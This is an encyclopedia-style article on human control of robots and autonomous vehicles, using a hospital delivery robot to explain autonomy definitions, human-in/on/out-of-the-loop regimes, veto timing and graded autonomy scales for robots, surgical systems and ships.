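# Human control of robots and autonomous vehicles: control regimes, autonomy levels, ethical constraints and regulation

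## Automation, autonomy and the division of a task between person and machine

Human control of robots and autonomous vehicles covers the ways people direct, watch and limit machines that do part of a task by themselves. These machines range from welding arms in car factories to driverless taxis. The subject spans engineering, psychology, ethics and law because it concerns how much of a task the machine performs, what it may do without human approval, and who is responsible for the result.

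Machines that steer themselves are older than computers. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) dates the first aircraft autopilot to 1912. For most of the time since, such machines have worked in places that people kept clear for them, such as fenced factory cells and railway tracks. The harder cases are those where a machine shares the floor or the road with people who never agreed to work alongside it.

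### A robot in a hospital corridor

A hospital corridor is a simple example of such a place. Suppose a delivery robot, a wheeled cabinet about waist-high, has to carry blood samples from a ward to the laboratory. Hospitals want such machines because trained staff lose time to errands. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022), a paper from the University of Tartu in Estonia on a field test of a robot fleet, lists carrying samples and equipment and guiding visitors around the building among those errands. *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot*, submitted in February 2025, presents HOSBOT, a hospital cart designed for the same need and built from units that can be combined in different ways.

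A hospital delivery robot meets a good deal of clutter between the ward and the laboratory. In autumn 2023, Relay Robotics ran its delivery robot through an obstacle course that imitated a hospital, with a moving wheelchair in a narrow passage, drip stands on wheels, steep ramps, and open drawers on supply cabinets. According to the firm's account in The Robot Report, a trade publication, the robot got past every obstacle within two and a half hours of being unboxed. That may well be true, but the claim comes from the seller, and the test doesn't show how the robot would cope with a real ward at visiting time.

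People complicate a robot's work because they try to guess what it will do next. Researchers from Tampere University observed a logistics robot at Tays, the university hospital in Tampere, Finland, and interviewed the logistics staff. The staff were looking forward to having such a robot, but they could not always tell where it was about to turn. They wanted clearer signals about turning and right of way, traffic rules for shared corridors, and guidance for emergencies.

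### The control loop

A robot like this one runs on a control loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that repeats many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's own position and speed. A program uses these measurements to decide what to do, and actuators, such as motors and brakes, carry it out. The sensors then measure the changed situation.

Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, describes an autonomous robot as three units that match these steps: sensing and perception, control and decision-making, and execution. He also relates machine decisions to the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that John Boyd developed for military pilots, who had to decide faster and more accurately than their opponents.

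Feedback is the return of an action's result to the sensors, and cruise control in a car is about the simplest example. The driver sets a speed *r*. The system measures the actual speed *y*, calculates the difference *e* = *r* − *y*, and sets the throttle to *u* = *K* × *e*, where *K* is a number the designer picks. When the car slows on a hill, *e* grows and the throttle opens further, so the system needs no map of the hill. (Real systems add a term for error that has built up over time, because proportional control alone leaves the car slightly too slow.) Without feedback, which engineers call open-loop control, the designer would have to work out the right throttle for every metre of road in advance, and an unforeseen gust of wind would make the calculation wrong.

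The middle step can be long or short. The delivery robot may keep a map, place each person on it and plan a route between them. It may also respond directly to a sensor reading, as when contact with the bumper cuts power to the motors. Designers often want a machine to do both, since an emergency stop that waits for a new plan may come too late.

### Automation and autonomy

In a narrow sense, automation is a fixed procedure in which the machine does what its designer decided in advance. Autonomy is the ability to choose actions towards a goal in circumstances that the designer could not list in advance. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the term "automation" more broadly, for any function that a device performs independently and that a person used to perform. That definition covers even the most independent robot, so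 the narrow sense is more useful for telling machines apart.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draws a similar distinction. Its vocabulary for the field, *Robotics* (2021), defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. A robot must have some degree of autonomy, so the vocabulary classifies a manipulator that a person operates entirely from a distance as a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

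A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), keeps that definition and distinguishes automated guided vehicles from mobile robots. An automated guided vehicle follows a predetermined path indicated by markers or external commands, whereas a mobile robot can travel under its own control. If a bed blocks the route in the hospital, the simplest guided vehicles stop until somebody moves the bed, while a mobile robot can look for a way round.

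Antsaklis defines autonomy more exactly, in terms of a set of goals *G* and a set of uncertainties *U*, in the machine or its environment, that bear on those goals. A system is autonomous with respect to *G* under *U* if it can achieve all the goals in *G* despite all the uncertainties in *U*, without external intervention.

A machine is therefore autonomous only with respect to a particular *G* and *U*, just as a solution is optimal only with respect to a particular quantity. For the delivery robot, *G* might be to bring the samples to the laboratory within ten minutes without touching anyone. *U* would then include wheelchairs, closed doors, wet floors and people who stop without warning. A robot that manages the trip at three in the morning, when the corridor is empty, has shown autonomy only under a small *U*, which is very little evidence that it could manage the trip during visiting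 hours.

Uncertainty belongs in the definition because a machine with perfect knowledge of itself and its surroundings would need no autonomy; its designer could program every movement in advance. Antsaklis compares an airport train with a car in a city. The train runs on rails that passengers are unlikely to cross, and its main uncertainty is how people flow in and out at each station. The car faces traffic lights, pedestrians, drivers who change lanes without warning, and weather that affects both its sensors and its braking distance. Both carry people, but the car's task is far harder because its uncertainty, *U*, is much larger. Much of practical robotics consists of reducing *U*, with rails, lanes or a rule against leaving beds in corridors.

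The definition also makes the border between automation and autonomy a gradual one. Cruise control counts as autonomous on this account, to a low degree: it holds one goal, a constant speed, against gusts and modest slopes, and fails when the road gets too steep. Antsaklis expresses the degree as a product,

*L* = *M*(*G*) × *M*(*U*),

where *M*(*G*) measures the number, difficulty and importance of the goals that the system achieves, and *M*(*U*) measures the uncertainties under which it achieves them. He then treats the amount of outside help that the system needs, *M*(*I*), as the inverse of *M*(*U*), which gives *L* = *M*(*G*) / *M*(*I*). His example is a home thermostat. A simple one keeps the house comfortable and saves energy only if the residents reset it when they leave or go to bed. A thermostat with occupancy sensors reaches the same goal with less of their help, so its autonomy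 is higher.

The formula is more useful for organizing ideas than for measuring machines. Antsaklis calls measurement non-trivial, and harder when two systems have different goals. He assumes the inverse relation between help and uncertainty and did not find it by experiment. A single number also leaves out a lot. A robot that scores 2 for goals and 8 for uncertainties gets the same overall score as one that scores 8 and 2, though a hospital would use them for quite different jobs. The numbered scales that industries use to grade autonomy are open to a similar criticism.

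The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for giving oneself one's own law, which the delivery robot does not do. People choose its destination and decide what counts as a successful trip, and the robot only finds the means. People also decide how reliable success has to be, since the definition allows goals of the form "achieve this with a probability of 95%". Someone therefore has to decide how probable it must be that the robot touches nobody, and that choice is not purely technical.

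### The four stages of a task

Antsaklis observes that how autonomous a system is depends on what one counts as part of it. A car with its driver keeps its lane despite wind and slopes, but the car alone may need help. It therefore matters which parts of the task the driver and the car each perform.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the best-known division of a task, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. Unlike the loop of sensing, deciding and acting, the model separates working out what is happening from choosing what to do about it.

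During acquisition, the robot's laser scanner and cameras register shapes ahead in the corridor, and its wheel sensors register its speed. Analysis identifies the shapes as a patient on crutches who is moving towards the robot and will reach the narrow part by the linen room at about the same time as it does. The next stage is to choose an action, such as waiting, slowing down, passing on the left or turning back. The motors and brakes then carry out the chosen movement.

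An error at one stage can affect every later stage. In Nahavandi's example, a machine that navigates by satellite may head in entirely the wrong direction if it receives counterfeit positioning signals, however good its later stages are. Analysis can also fail when every sensor works. A robot may detect six people around a trolley but not recognise that they are trying to restart a heart. To address this problem in emergency departments, computer scientists at the University of California San Diego developed a navigation system that, according to Tech Briefs, identifies a group doing critical work (analysis) and steers around it (choice).

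The use of the model shows best in machines that are highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. Here are four ways of getting the same samples down the same corridor:

| Machine | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley with a proximity alarm, pushed by a porter | Porter and sensor | Mostly the porter; the alarm only marks that something is near | Porter | Porter |
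| Cart that a person drives from another room | Cameras on the cart | Remote driver | Remote driver | Motors |
| Guided vehicle on a marked path | Machine | Machine, within narrow limits | The designer, beforehand | Motors |
| Delivery robot | Machine | Machine | Machine, with a call to staff when it finds no way through | Motors |

A single grade cannot capture the difference between the remotely driven cart in the second row and the guided vehicle in the third. A person makes all the judgements for the cart and relies entirely on cameras for information. The guided vehicle needs nobody during the trip but makes almost no judgements.

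Separating analysis from choice also helps show how much control a person has over a robot's action. Suppose the robot sends a nurse the message "corridor blocked by visitors, proceed slowly?" and she presses yes. Formally, she has made the choice. But if the visitors are actually a resuscitation team, the robot's mistaken analysis had largely determined the outcome before she saw the question. Her control over the action therefore depends on what she knows and where that knowledge comes from.

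Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They stress that automation changes human work rather than simply taking it over. The nurse who used to walk to the laboratory now loads the cabinet, steps aside for it, and frees it when it gets stuck behind a bed. This saves her some work but also adds new work, at times she does not choose.

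There is reason to doubt that the model also predicts how people behave. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree with him that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions disagree with observations from real work. They want the field to move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems that designers of real operating environments face. The four stages can still record who does what, but the objection is a reason not to infer from that record how attentive the nurse will be.

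### Why the division raises ethical questions

Speed is one reason a person cannot approve each of a robot's decisions. Suppose a robot moves at one metre per second, a slow walk, and runs its control loop ten times a second. It covers ten centimetres between decisions. If a person takes a second to notice a problem and press a button, the robot travels a metre and makes ten decisions in that time. Any approval therefore has to cover something larger, such as the trip, the route or entry into a particular ward. The control regimes called human in, on and out of the loop differ in which actions need a person's approval, which need only a person watching and which need neither.

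The robot can also harm bystanders. The patient on crutches gains nothing from this delivery, did not ask for it, and may not have known that the building had robots. Her interests can also conflict with the success of the task, because a robot that passes closer to people will arrive sooner. Nahavandi puts human safety first and efficiency second, but a robot that allowed no risk at all could never make a delivery. Someone has to decide how close the robot may come to people, and how much it may delay a blood sample to keep a greater distance, given that another patient is waiting on that sample.

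The third difficulty is deciding who is responsible for harm. If a porter pushes a trolley into a patient, one person saw her, judged the distance, chose to carry on and did the pushing. When a robot moves the trolley, those stages are divided between people and machines, and responsibility is harder to assign. The scanner may have missed her crutches, or the software may have classified her as standing still. A manager may have set the speed too high, and the member of staff who could have stopped the robot may have been supervising two others. The people responsible for each stage can, with some justification, blame the others.

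People have three main ways to manage robots and autonomous vehicles. The first is human control, which places a person in or beside the control loop with the power to approve, correct or stop the machine's actions. The second is built-in constraints, which are limits in the machine's software or hardware, such as a lower top speed near people or a ward that the robot may not enter. Nahavandi expects supervisors to impose such limits at first and relax them as their confidence grows, provided that the robot's verified trustworthiness has grown too. The third is law, which can determine what a manufacturer may sell, who has to keep watch, and who pays for injuries.

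Each instrument depends on something that can fail. A stop button does little if the person beside it is looking elsewhere, and a speed limit near people works only when the sensors detect them. The law can require both, but there must still be a way to check whether they work in a real corridor.

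## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Engineers, lawyers and military planners commonly sort human control of machines into three regimes, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine does not act until somebody approves the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless the person watching stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody is in place to approve or stop the individual action.

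Suppose a hospital robot delivering a blood sample finds visitors standing across most of the corridor. If a nurse is in the loop, the robot stops, asks her for permission to squeeze past, and waits for her answer. If she is on the loop, it notifies her that it will pass in eight seconds unless she cancels. If she is out of the loop, it passes without notifying her. When the nurse is at lunch, waiting for permission delays the sample, whereas the notice lets the robot squeeze past with nobody checking. Waiting for approval is therefore the cautious choice wherever standing still is harmless, but less clearly so when the robot is blocking a fire door.

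Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make much the same distinction in causal terms. A person in the loop is part of the causal chain that produces the action, so the action cannot happen without her. A person on the loop is outside that chain but can prevent, change or override its outcome. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which applies their taxonomy, stresses that the two roles differ in kind, not in degree.

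In-the-loop control is the strongest regime only if the person in the loop thinks about what she approves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the strongest and the slowest, but a supervisor on the loop with a clear view and plenty of time to object may well have more control than a colleague in the loop who approves two hundred requests a shift without reading them.

### Where the terms come from

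The idea is older than the three labels. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called it human supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes his strict definition, in which operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop". The person works in a slower cycle around that loop.

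In an essay on automation, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The supervisor does only some of this work while the robot is moving. For the delivery robot, someone plans the rounds, enters them, monitors the robot's progress, works out why it has stopped by the linen room, frees it, and changes the round so that it doesn't get stuck again.

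Sheridan's supervisor would today count as on the loop for most of the trip. Yet *Society-in-the-Loop* treats supervisory control as a source of the idea of the human *in* the loop, and applies that phrase to any automated process in which an operator is a crucial component. Part of the confusion arises because the term comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human in the loop is there to prevent unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human is there to authorise consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback that developers use for training. Only the weapons usage clearly implies that the machine waits for human approval.

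Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the organisation wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, set the three terms side by side. It distinguished robots that select targets and use force only on a human command, robots that do so under an operator who can override them, and robots that do so without any human input. The US Air Force had already predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. Human Rights Watch did not take that label at face value. Its category of "fully autonomous weapons" includes on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. (The US weapons directive of 2012 also counts supervised systems as autonomous, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted.)

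Nahavandi applied the distinction to robots in general. In his account, a robot with a human in the loop works alone for a while, then halts and waits for a command before continuing. A robot with a human on the loop can finish the whole task, but the supervisor can veto or stop it. He saw on-the-loop control increasingly replacing in-the-loop control. He added that an on-the-loop robot becomes fully autonomous if its supervisor lets it do the task entirely on its own, so the regime depends partly on what the supervisor does, as well as on the robot's design.

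A fourth term, human in command, is used in Europe. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), drawn up by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists it alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop approaches. It means the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use the system. In the hospital, this is management's power to keep robots out of the corridors during visiting hours. That power is separate from the question of what a robot does when its human supervisor doesn't respond, since management could hold it over robots that wait for approval, accept a veto or do neither.

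The European definitions of the two older terms are looser than they look. The expert group's text, as reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, defines human in the loop as the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle. A robot that would carry on if nobody intervened meets that definition, although its supervisor is only on the loop if the test is what the robot does when the supervisor stays silent. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published the same day as the expert group's text, dropped the words "capability for" and so required the intervention itself. Both texts add that intervention in every cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. The Commission's answer is that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance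 a system needs.

### Which loop?

All these definitions depend on knowing which loop is meant. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues that people who use the terms often fail to specify this. Its example is an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to the area where the target is expected, searches with its own radar and calculates how to intercept it. A person is in the loop for the launch and out of the loop for the guidance, so a government could truthfully describe the same weapon either way.

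A delivery in the hospital contains a good many more decisions than that. Here is how one might look in a hospital that describes its robots as being under human control:

| Decision | What happens if staff say nothing | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Start the trip to the laboratory | The robot stays on the ward | In the loop |
| Take a longer route because a lift is out of order | The robot shows the new route for thirty seconds, then sets off | On the loop |
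| Enter the intensive care unit | The robot waits at the door | In the loop |
| Pass a patient on crutches on the left | The robot passes her | Out of the loop |
| Correct speed and steering, ten times a second | The robot makes the corrections | Out of the loop |

A claim of human control means little unless it is clear which decision the person controls: the mission, the plan or a single movement. The hospital robot has a person in the loop in the sense that no trip begins without one, but no person decided how close it came to the patient on crutches.

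The answer may also change during the trip. If the robot gets stuck behind a bed and a porter drives it out by remote control, the porter is in the loop for every movement until the robot is free.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop much further, to the requirements, design, development, deployment, operation and governance of a system. This has some merit, because people do shape a robot's conduct at each of those points. But under a definition this wide, the makers of almost any machine could claim a human in the loop, and the term would not help the patient understand her encounter in the corridor.

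Putting a person in the smallest loop doesn't work either, because nobody can approve ten steering corrections a second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the regime to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. It adds a level "over the loop", where people set objectives and review overall performance, but acknowledges that they notice harm to individuals late. Under this approach, it makes sense for the robot to wait at the door of intensive care and to steer on its own. Passing close to a patient on crutches is harder to classify, because the patient is vulnerable but the robot has to decide quickly.

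### The time a veto needs

On-the-loop control depends on a veto, and a veto takes time. Let *n* be the time the supervisor needs to notice the alert, *d* the time to decide and *a* the time to act. Let *W* be the window, which runs from the alert to the last moment at which the supervisor can still prevent the action. The veto is real only if

*n* + *d* + *a* < *W*.

If the nurse who gets eight seconds' notice needs 1.5 seconds to notice the alert, 3 to decide and 0.5 to press the button, she can respond in 5 seconds, which is within the time available. To give her eight seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second has to raise the alert about eight metres before it reaches the visitors.

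If a second robot in another corridor raises an alert at the same moment, she spends 5 seconds on the first robot and then another 5 on the second. She would press the button for the second robot after 10 seconds, but it moves after 8. Even if she notices both alerts in one glance, the second decision and button press bring the total to 8.5 seconds, which is still too late. Although the system is nominally on the loop, it is effectively out of the loop for the second robot.

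Alerts can overlap often enough to delay the nurse's responses even when her average workload is low. Suppose the hospital's robots together raise an average of two alerts a minute, at random moments, and she takes them in order at five seconds each. She is busy for an average of only ten seconds a minute, but by the standard formula for a queue of this kind, she would reach about 8 percent of alerts too late, or nine to ten an hour.

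Robotics researchers have long studied how one operator can control many robots. They call the number of robots that one person can control "fan-out", and *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) describes studies that apply queueing theory to it. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) considers robots that detect their own difficulties and send the operator a request, which makes the operator the bottleneck. Researchers have tried serving these requests in order of arrival, shortest job first, or by priority.

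Much of that work tries to reduce the time robots spend waiting. This is the right measure when a human is in the loop, because a robot in the queue only loses time. But a robot that acts at the end of its window does not wait, so a queue can leave the supervisor no chance to veto its action. Taking the alert with the shortest remaining window first would help in some cases, but not when two equal windows open together. A better design would have the second robot hold its position until the nurse had dealt with the first. Silence would then mean "stop" whenever she was busy, though some samples would arrive late.

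Some systems give a supervisor too little time to intervene. *Losing Humanity* quotes Peter Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare, on a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operator has half a second to override it, less time than the nurse needs just to notice an alert.

The time needed to decide also depends on the question. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU oversight body, points out that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. In the corridor, the nurse can see at once that people are standing there, but she may need much longer to tell visitors from a resuscitation team. The 1.5 seconds also apply only if she is paying attention, which becomes less likely the longer she watches.

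### Hard cases

The nurse may approve every request from habit. She is still in the loop if the test is what happens when she stays silent, because the robot waits until she presses yes. But if she would press yes to anything, the robot's analysis determines the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that in-the-loop approval will become rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The EDPS uses Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that follow a system's recommendation, and advises organisations to presume that a system is automated where operators rely on it heavily.

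Performance targets can encourage operators to approve requests out of habit. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices, but according to EDPS their targets rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without a proper review. Baum and Laux see a further difficulty in the role itself, because being in the loop makes a person familiar with the system but may leave her without the critical distance that oversight requires. A nurse who is waiting for her own patient's results has a reason to press yes. Requiring her approval still keeps the robot from moving when she is away, but her approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the corridor. The hospital could test whether she checks by occasionally sending her a request she should refuse.

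Oversight also fails when the person with the stop button lacks information. A porter in a basement might have a red button for each of six robots but no camera. He is formally on the loop, because the robots act unless he presses a button. But he may first hear of a collision by telephone, so his *n* in the formula has no upper limit and no window is long enough. EDPS, following Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that suit the role. The porter meets the first, fails the second, and may not meet the other two.

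A screen would help the porter, though perhaps less than it seems. If it shows a map with the robot's own label, "visitors", a wrong label can mislead him as it could the nurse. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* explains Baum and Laux's distinction between complementary oversight, where person and system judge independently, and hybrid oversight, where the system's representations partly make up the person's judgement. A plain camera picture beside the label would leave the porter's judgement somewhat more independent.

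The definitions differ most clearly on a person who sets the rules in advance. Suppose a manager bars the robots from the maternity ward during visiting hours and goes home. The European definition of human on the loop includes intervention during the design cycle, which might cover her. Baum and Laux's taxonomy counts "anticipatory" oversight as on-the-loop control, which seems to cover her too. Judged by the question about silence, she is out of the loop for everything the robots do that evening, because she is not there to stop any of it.

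The stricter answer is more useful because it makes clear that nobody will deal with unforeseen cases that the rule doesn't cover. Her control may still be valuable. The rule needs no reaction time and still applies at three in the morning, when a supervisor may be half asleep. For a known danger in a fixed place, it may well protect patients better than a veto would.

In emergency braking, the person drives and the machine corrects her, which reverses the usual roles. At 50 kilometres per hour a car travels almost 70 metres in the five seconds that the nurse's veto took, so asking the driver for approval would take too long. She is not in the loop, because the car brakes even if she does nothing. She is on the loop if she can cancel the braking with a firm push on the accelerator. If the car brakes regardless, she is out of the loop for that one movement, although she controls everything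 else.

Many people would accept that in a car, because the intervention is short and a needless stop usually does less harm than a collision. The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason not to extend the argument to every machine that acts against its operator. Its automatic stabiliser system sometimes pushed the nose down when the pilots did not expect it. They could override the system, but this was of little use when they could not work out in time what it was doing. EDPS reports that, with limited transparency and inadequate training, pilots hesitated or struggled to override it, and that this failure of coordination contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

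## Scales that grade the autonomy of robots

The three regimes group very different arrangements. For example, a nurse who plans the robot's route herself and a nurse who approves its only suggestion are both in the loop. Engineers have therefore built finer scales, most with four to ten grades, to describe how much of a task a machine performs without a person.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

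The best-known scale comes from work on undersea machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. One system then being built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was neither fully manual nor fully automatic. An operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt, have the computer repeat the job, and take back control by pulling on the control stick.

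The wording of the ten levels has changed a little since 1978. Engineers now usually give them like this:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Chooses whether to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves |
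| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Learns of it by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Learns what the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Has no part |

The person chooses the action up to Level 4, approves it at Level 5, can only veto it at Level 6, and from Level 7 finds out afterwards, if at all. She is thus in the loop at Levels 1 to 5, on the loop at Level 6, and out of the loop for that action from Level 7. A prompt report may still let her correct the next action.

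The numbers rank the levels but do not measure the distance between them. Moving from Level 5 to Level 6 reverses what happens when the human does not respond, whereas moving from Level 8 to Level 9 changes only who initiates a report. It is therefore meaningless to average the levels of two functions or to call a Level 8 machine twice as autonomous as a Level 4 one. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected.

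Each level also describes a single decision, so a robot can operate at several levels on one trip. The hospital robot is at Level 5 when it waits for permission to enter intensive care. It is at Level 6 when it displays a detour for thirty seconds and then sets off, and at Level 8 when it passes a patient on crutches and leaves only a log entry that staff can look up.

### From one number to several

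Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by setting a separate level for each of their four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each machine therefore has four levels instead of a single grade. Two robots that both wait for a nurse's approval would have the same level for choosing an action, but different levels for analysis if one sent her a plain camera picture and the other sent only the label "visitors".

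A profile of this kind still leaves out how hard the job is. To address this, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology worked with other agencies and industry to develop the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, which describes a machine along three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment, and its independence from human help. A robot that crosses an empty corridor unaided and one that crosses a crowded emergency department unaided score equally for independence, but the second scores much higher for environmental difficulty.

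The ALFUS axes closely resemble the goals, uncertainties and outside help in Antsaklis's formula. Antsaklis combines his measures into one number, while ALFUS keeps them separate, so a buyer can see whether a machine is good at hard missions or only at easy ones in difficult places. But someone still has to score the difficulty of an environment such as a corridor, and difficulty has no natural unit.

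ALFUS also has a simpler list of four operating modes, which the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) presents alongside several scales for ships. In remote control, the operator watches the machine directly and controls it continuously. In teleoperation, the operator relies on the machine's sensors and may give it a stream of small goals instead of steering it. A semi-autonomous machine works alone between interactions with people, and a fully autonomous one completes its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention.

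*Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014), by Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers, presents a scale designed for robots that work among people. The scale also has ten levels, from manual operation to full autonomy, and each level specifies whether the person, the robot or both sense, plan and act. Some of the middle levels differ in who takes the initiative. In one form of shared control, the person watches the robot and steps in when it has trouble, while in another the robot asks for help.

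Beer and her colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing a level. The designer first specifies the task and its surroundings, then decides which parts of the task the robot should perform and to what extent. She then places the robot on the scale and considers how that level will affect the people around it, including whether they will accept the robot and understand what it is doing. For the delivery robot, she might start with full route planning, realise that staff could not tell where the robot was about to turn, and have it display its route or keep to a fixed one. The level results from these design decisions, so a designer who started by choosing Level 8 would be reversing the procedure.

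### Surgical robots

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a six-level scale for medical robots in 2017. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapted it to surgery, with these definitions:

- Level 0, no autonomy: the surgeon works without robotic equipment.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the surgeon controls every movement continuously, while the robot may filter out tremor or resist movement beyond a set boundary.
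- Level 2, task autonomy: the robot performs a preprogrammed action that the surgeon selects and for which she supplies the necessary information.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot proposes plans for the particular patient, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out.
- Level 4, high-level autonomy: the robot selects the best plan itself and, once the surgeon approves, can complete the procedure even if she never intervenes.
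- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot needs no approval and handles every complication itself.

Lee and colleagues then searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and identified 49 robots, of which 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5. The da Vinci system, probably the most familiar surgical robot, moves only as the surgeon directs. One Level 3 robot plans the bone cuts for knee and hip surgery and mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Another positions the needle for prostate biopsies, and the third harvests hair follicles for transplants.

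A robot's level does not indicate how dangerous or skilled it is. A hair-transplant robot ranks near the top of the list, but a mistake with a Level 1 robot in the chest could do far more harm. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. They also graded each robot by its highest capability, so a single advanced function raises the whole robot's level.

More recent writers have not applied this kind of scale consistently. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on the future operating room, puts bone-milling robots and the lasers that reshape the cornea at Level 4 because they cut tissue by themselves, following a programmed sequence under supervision. Lee and colleagues instead consider who made the plan. By their wording, a laser that runs a programmed sequence with the surgeon's settings would seem to belong at Level 2.

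Some papers also repeat the numbers without their definitions. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the finding that 6 percent of cleared robots have reached Level 3, but describes these robots as capable of tasks "such as suturing or tissue manipulation". None of the three Level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues found is a suturing robot.

Some of this confusion may arise because the six-level scale simplifies a more detailed scheme, as Nagy and Haidegger (2022) show in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. That scheme, from a 2017 technical report of the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes a medical robot by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A bone-milling robot does nearly all the executing but much less of the selecting, so anyone who gives it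 a single number has to decide which function counts for more.

### Ships

In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the global regulator of shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy for ships. At the first, seafarers on board operate the ship with some automated functions and decision support. At the second, people control the ship from another location but seafarers remain on board, and at the third, people control it remotely with no one on board. At the fourth, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself. A ship may change degree during a voyage.

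These degrees mix two questions, where the people are and who decides. The second and third degrees differ only in whether there are seafarers on board, so the computer may do as much at one as at the other. The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships separates the questions in a grid, with the ship's operational autonomy on one axis and the manning of the bridge on the other.

Other maritime bodies have focused on who decides, but they disagree about how to treat the operator's veto. A British industry code has six levels of control, including a "delegated" level at which the ship announces what it intends to do and acts unless the operator objects within a set time. The five degrees defined by Bureau Veritas, a certification company, include no such level, so ships either wait for confirmation or act without waiting. In its two highest degrees, the machine performs all four stages of the task,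 and the only difference is whether it informs the crew outside emergencies. The American Bureau of Shipping keeps Sheridan's veto but groups it with acting first and informing afterwards. It calls both "human in the loop", although the computer needs nobody's approval in either case.

### One robot, three grades

Here is how the delivery robot comes out on three of these scales, with the IMO's degrees stretched to cover a machine on wheels:

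| Scale | Grade | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, at the door of intensive care | 5 of 10 | The robot waits for approval |
| ALFUS operating modes | Semi-autonomous, third of four | It works alone between calls to staff |
| IMO degrees | 4 of 4 | Its own software decides how to move |

The robot is in the middle of the first scale and at the top of the last because the scales measure different things. If the hospital stopped requiring permission at the door, the robot's grade on the first scale would rise and the other two would stay the same. If a porter drove the robot by camera for the whole trip, all three grades would fall, to Level 1 on the first scale, teleoperation on the second and the third degree on the last.

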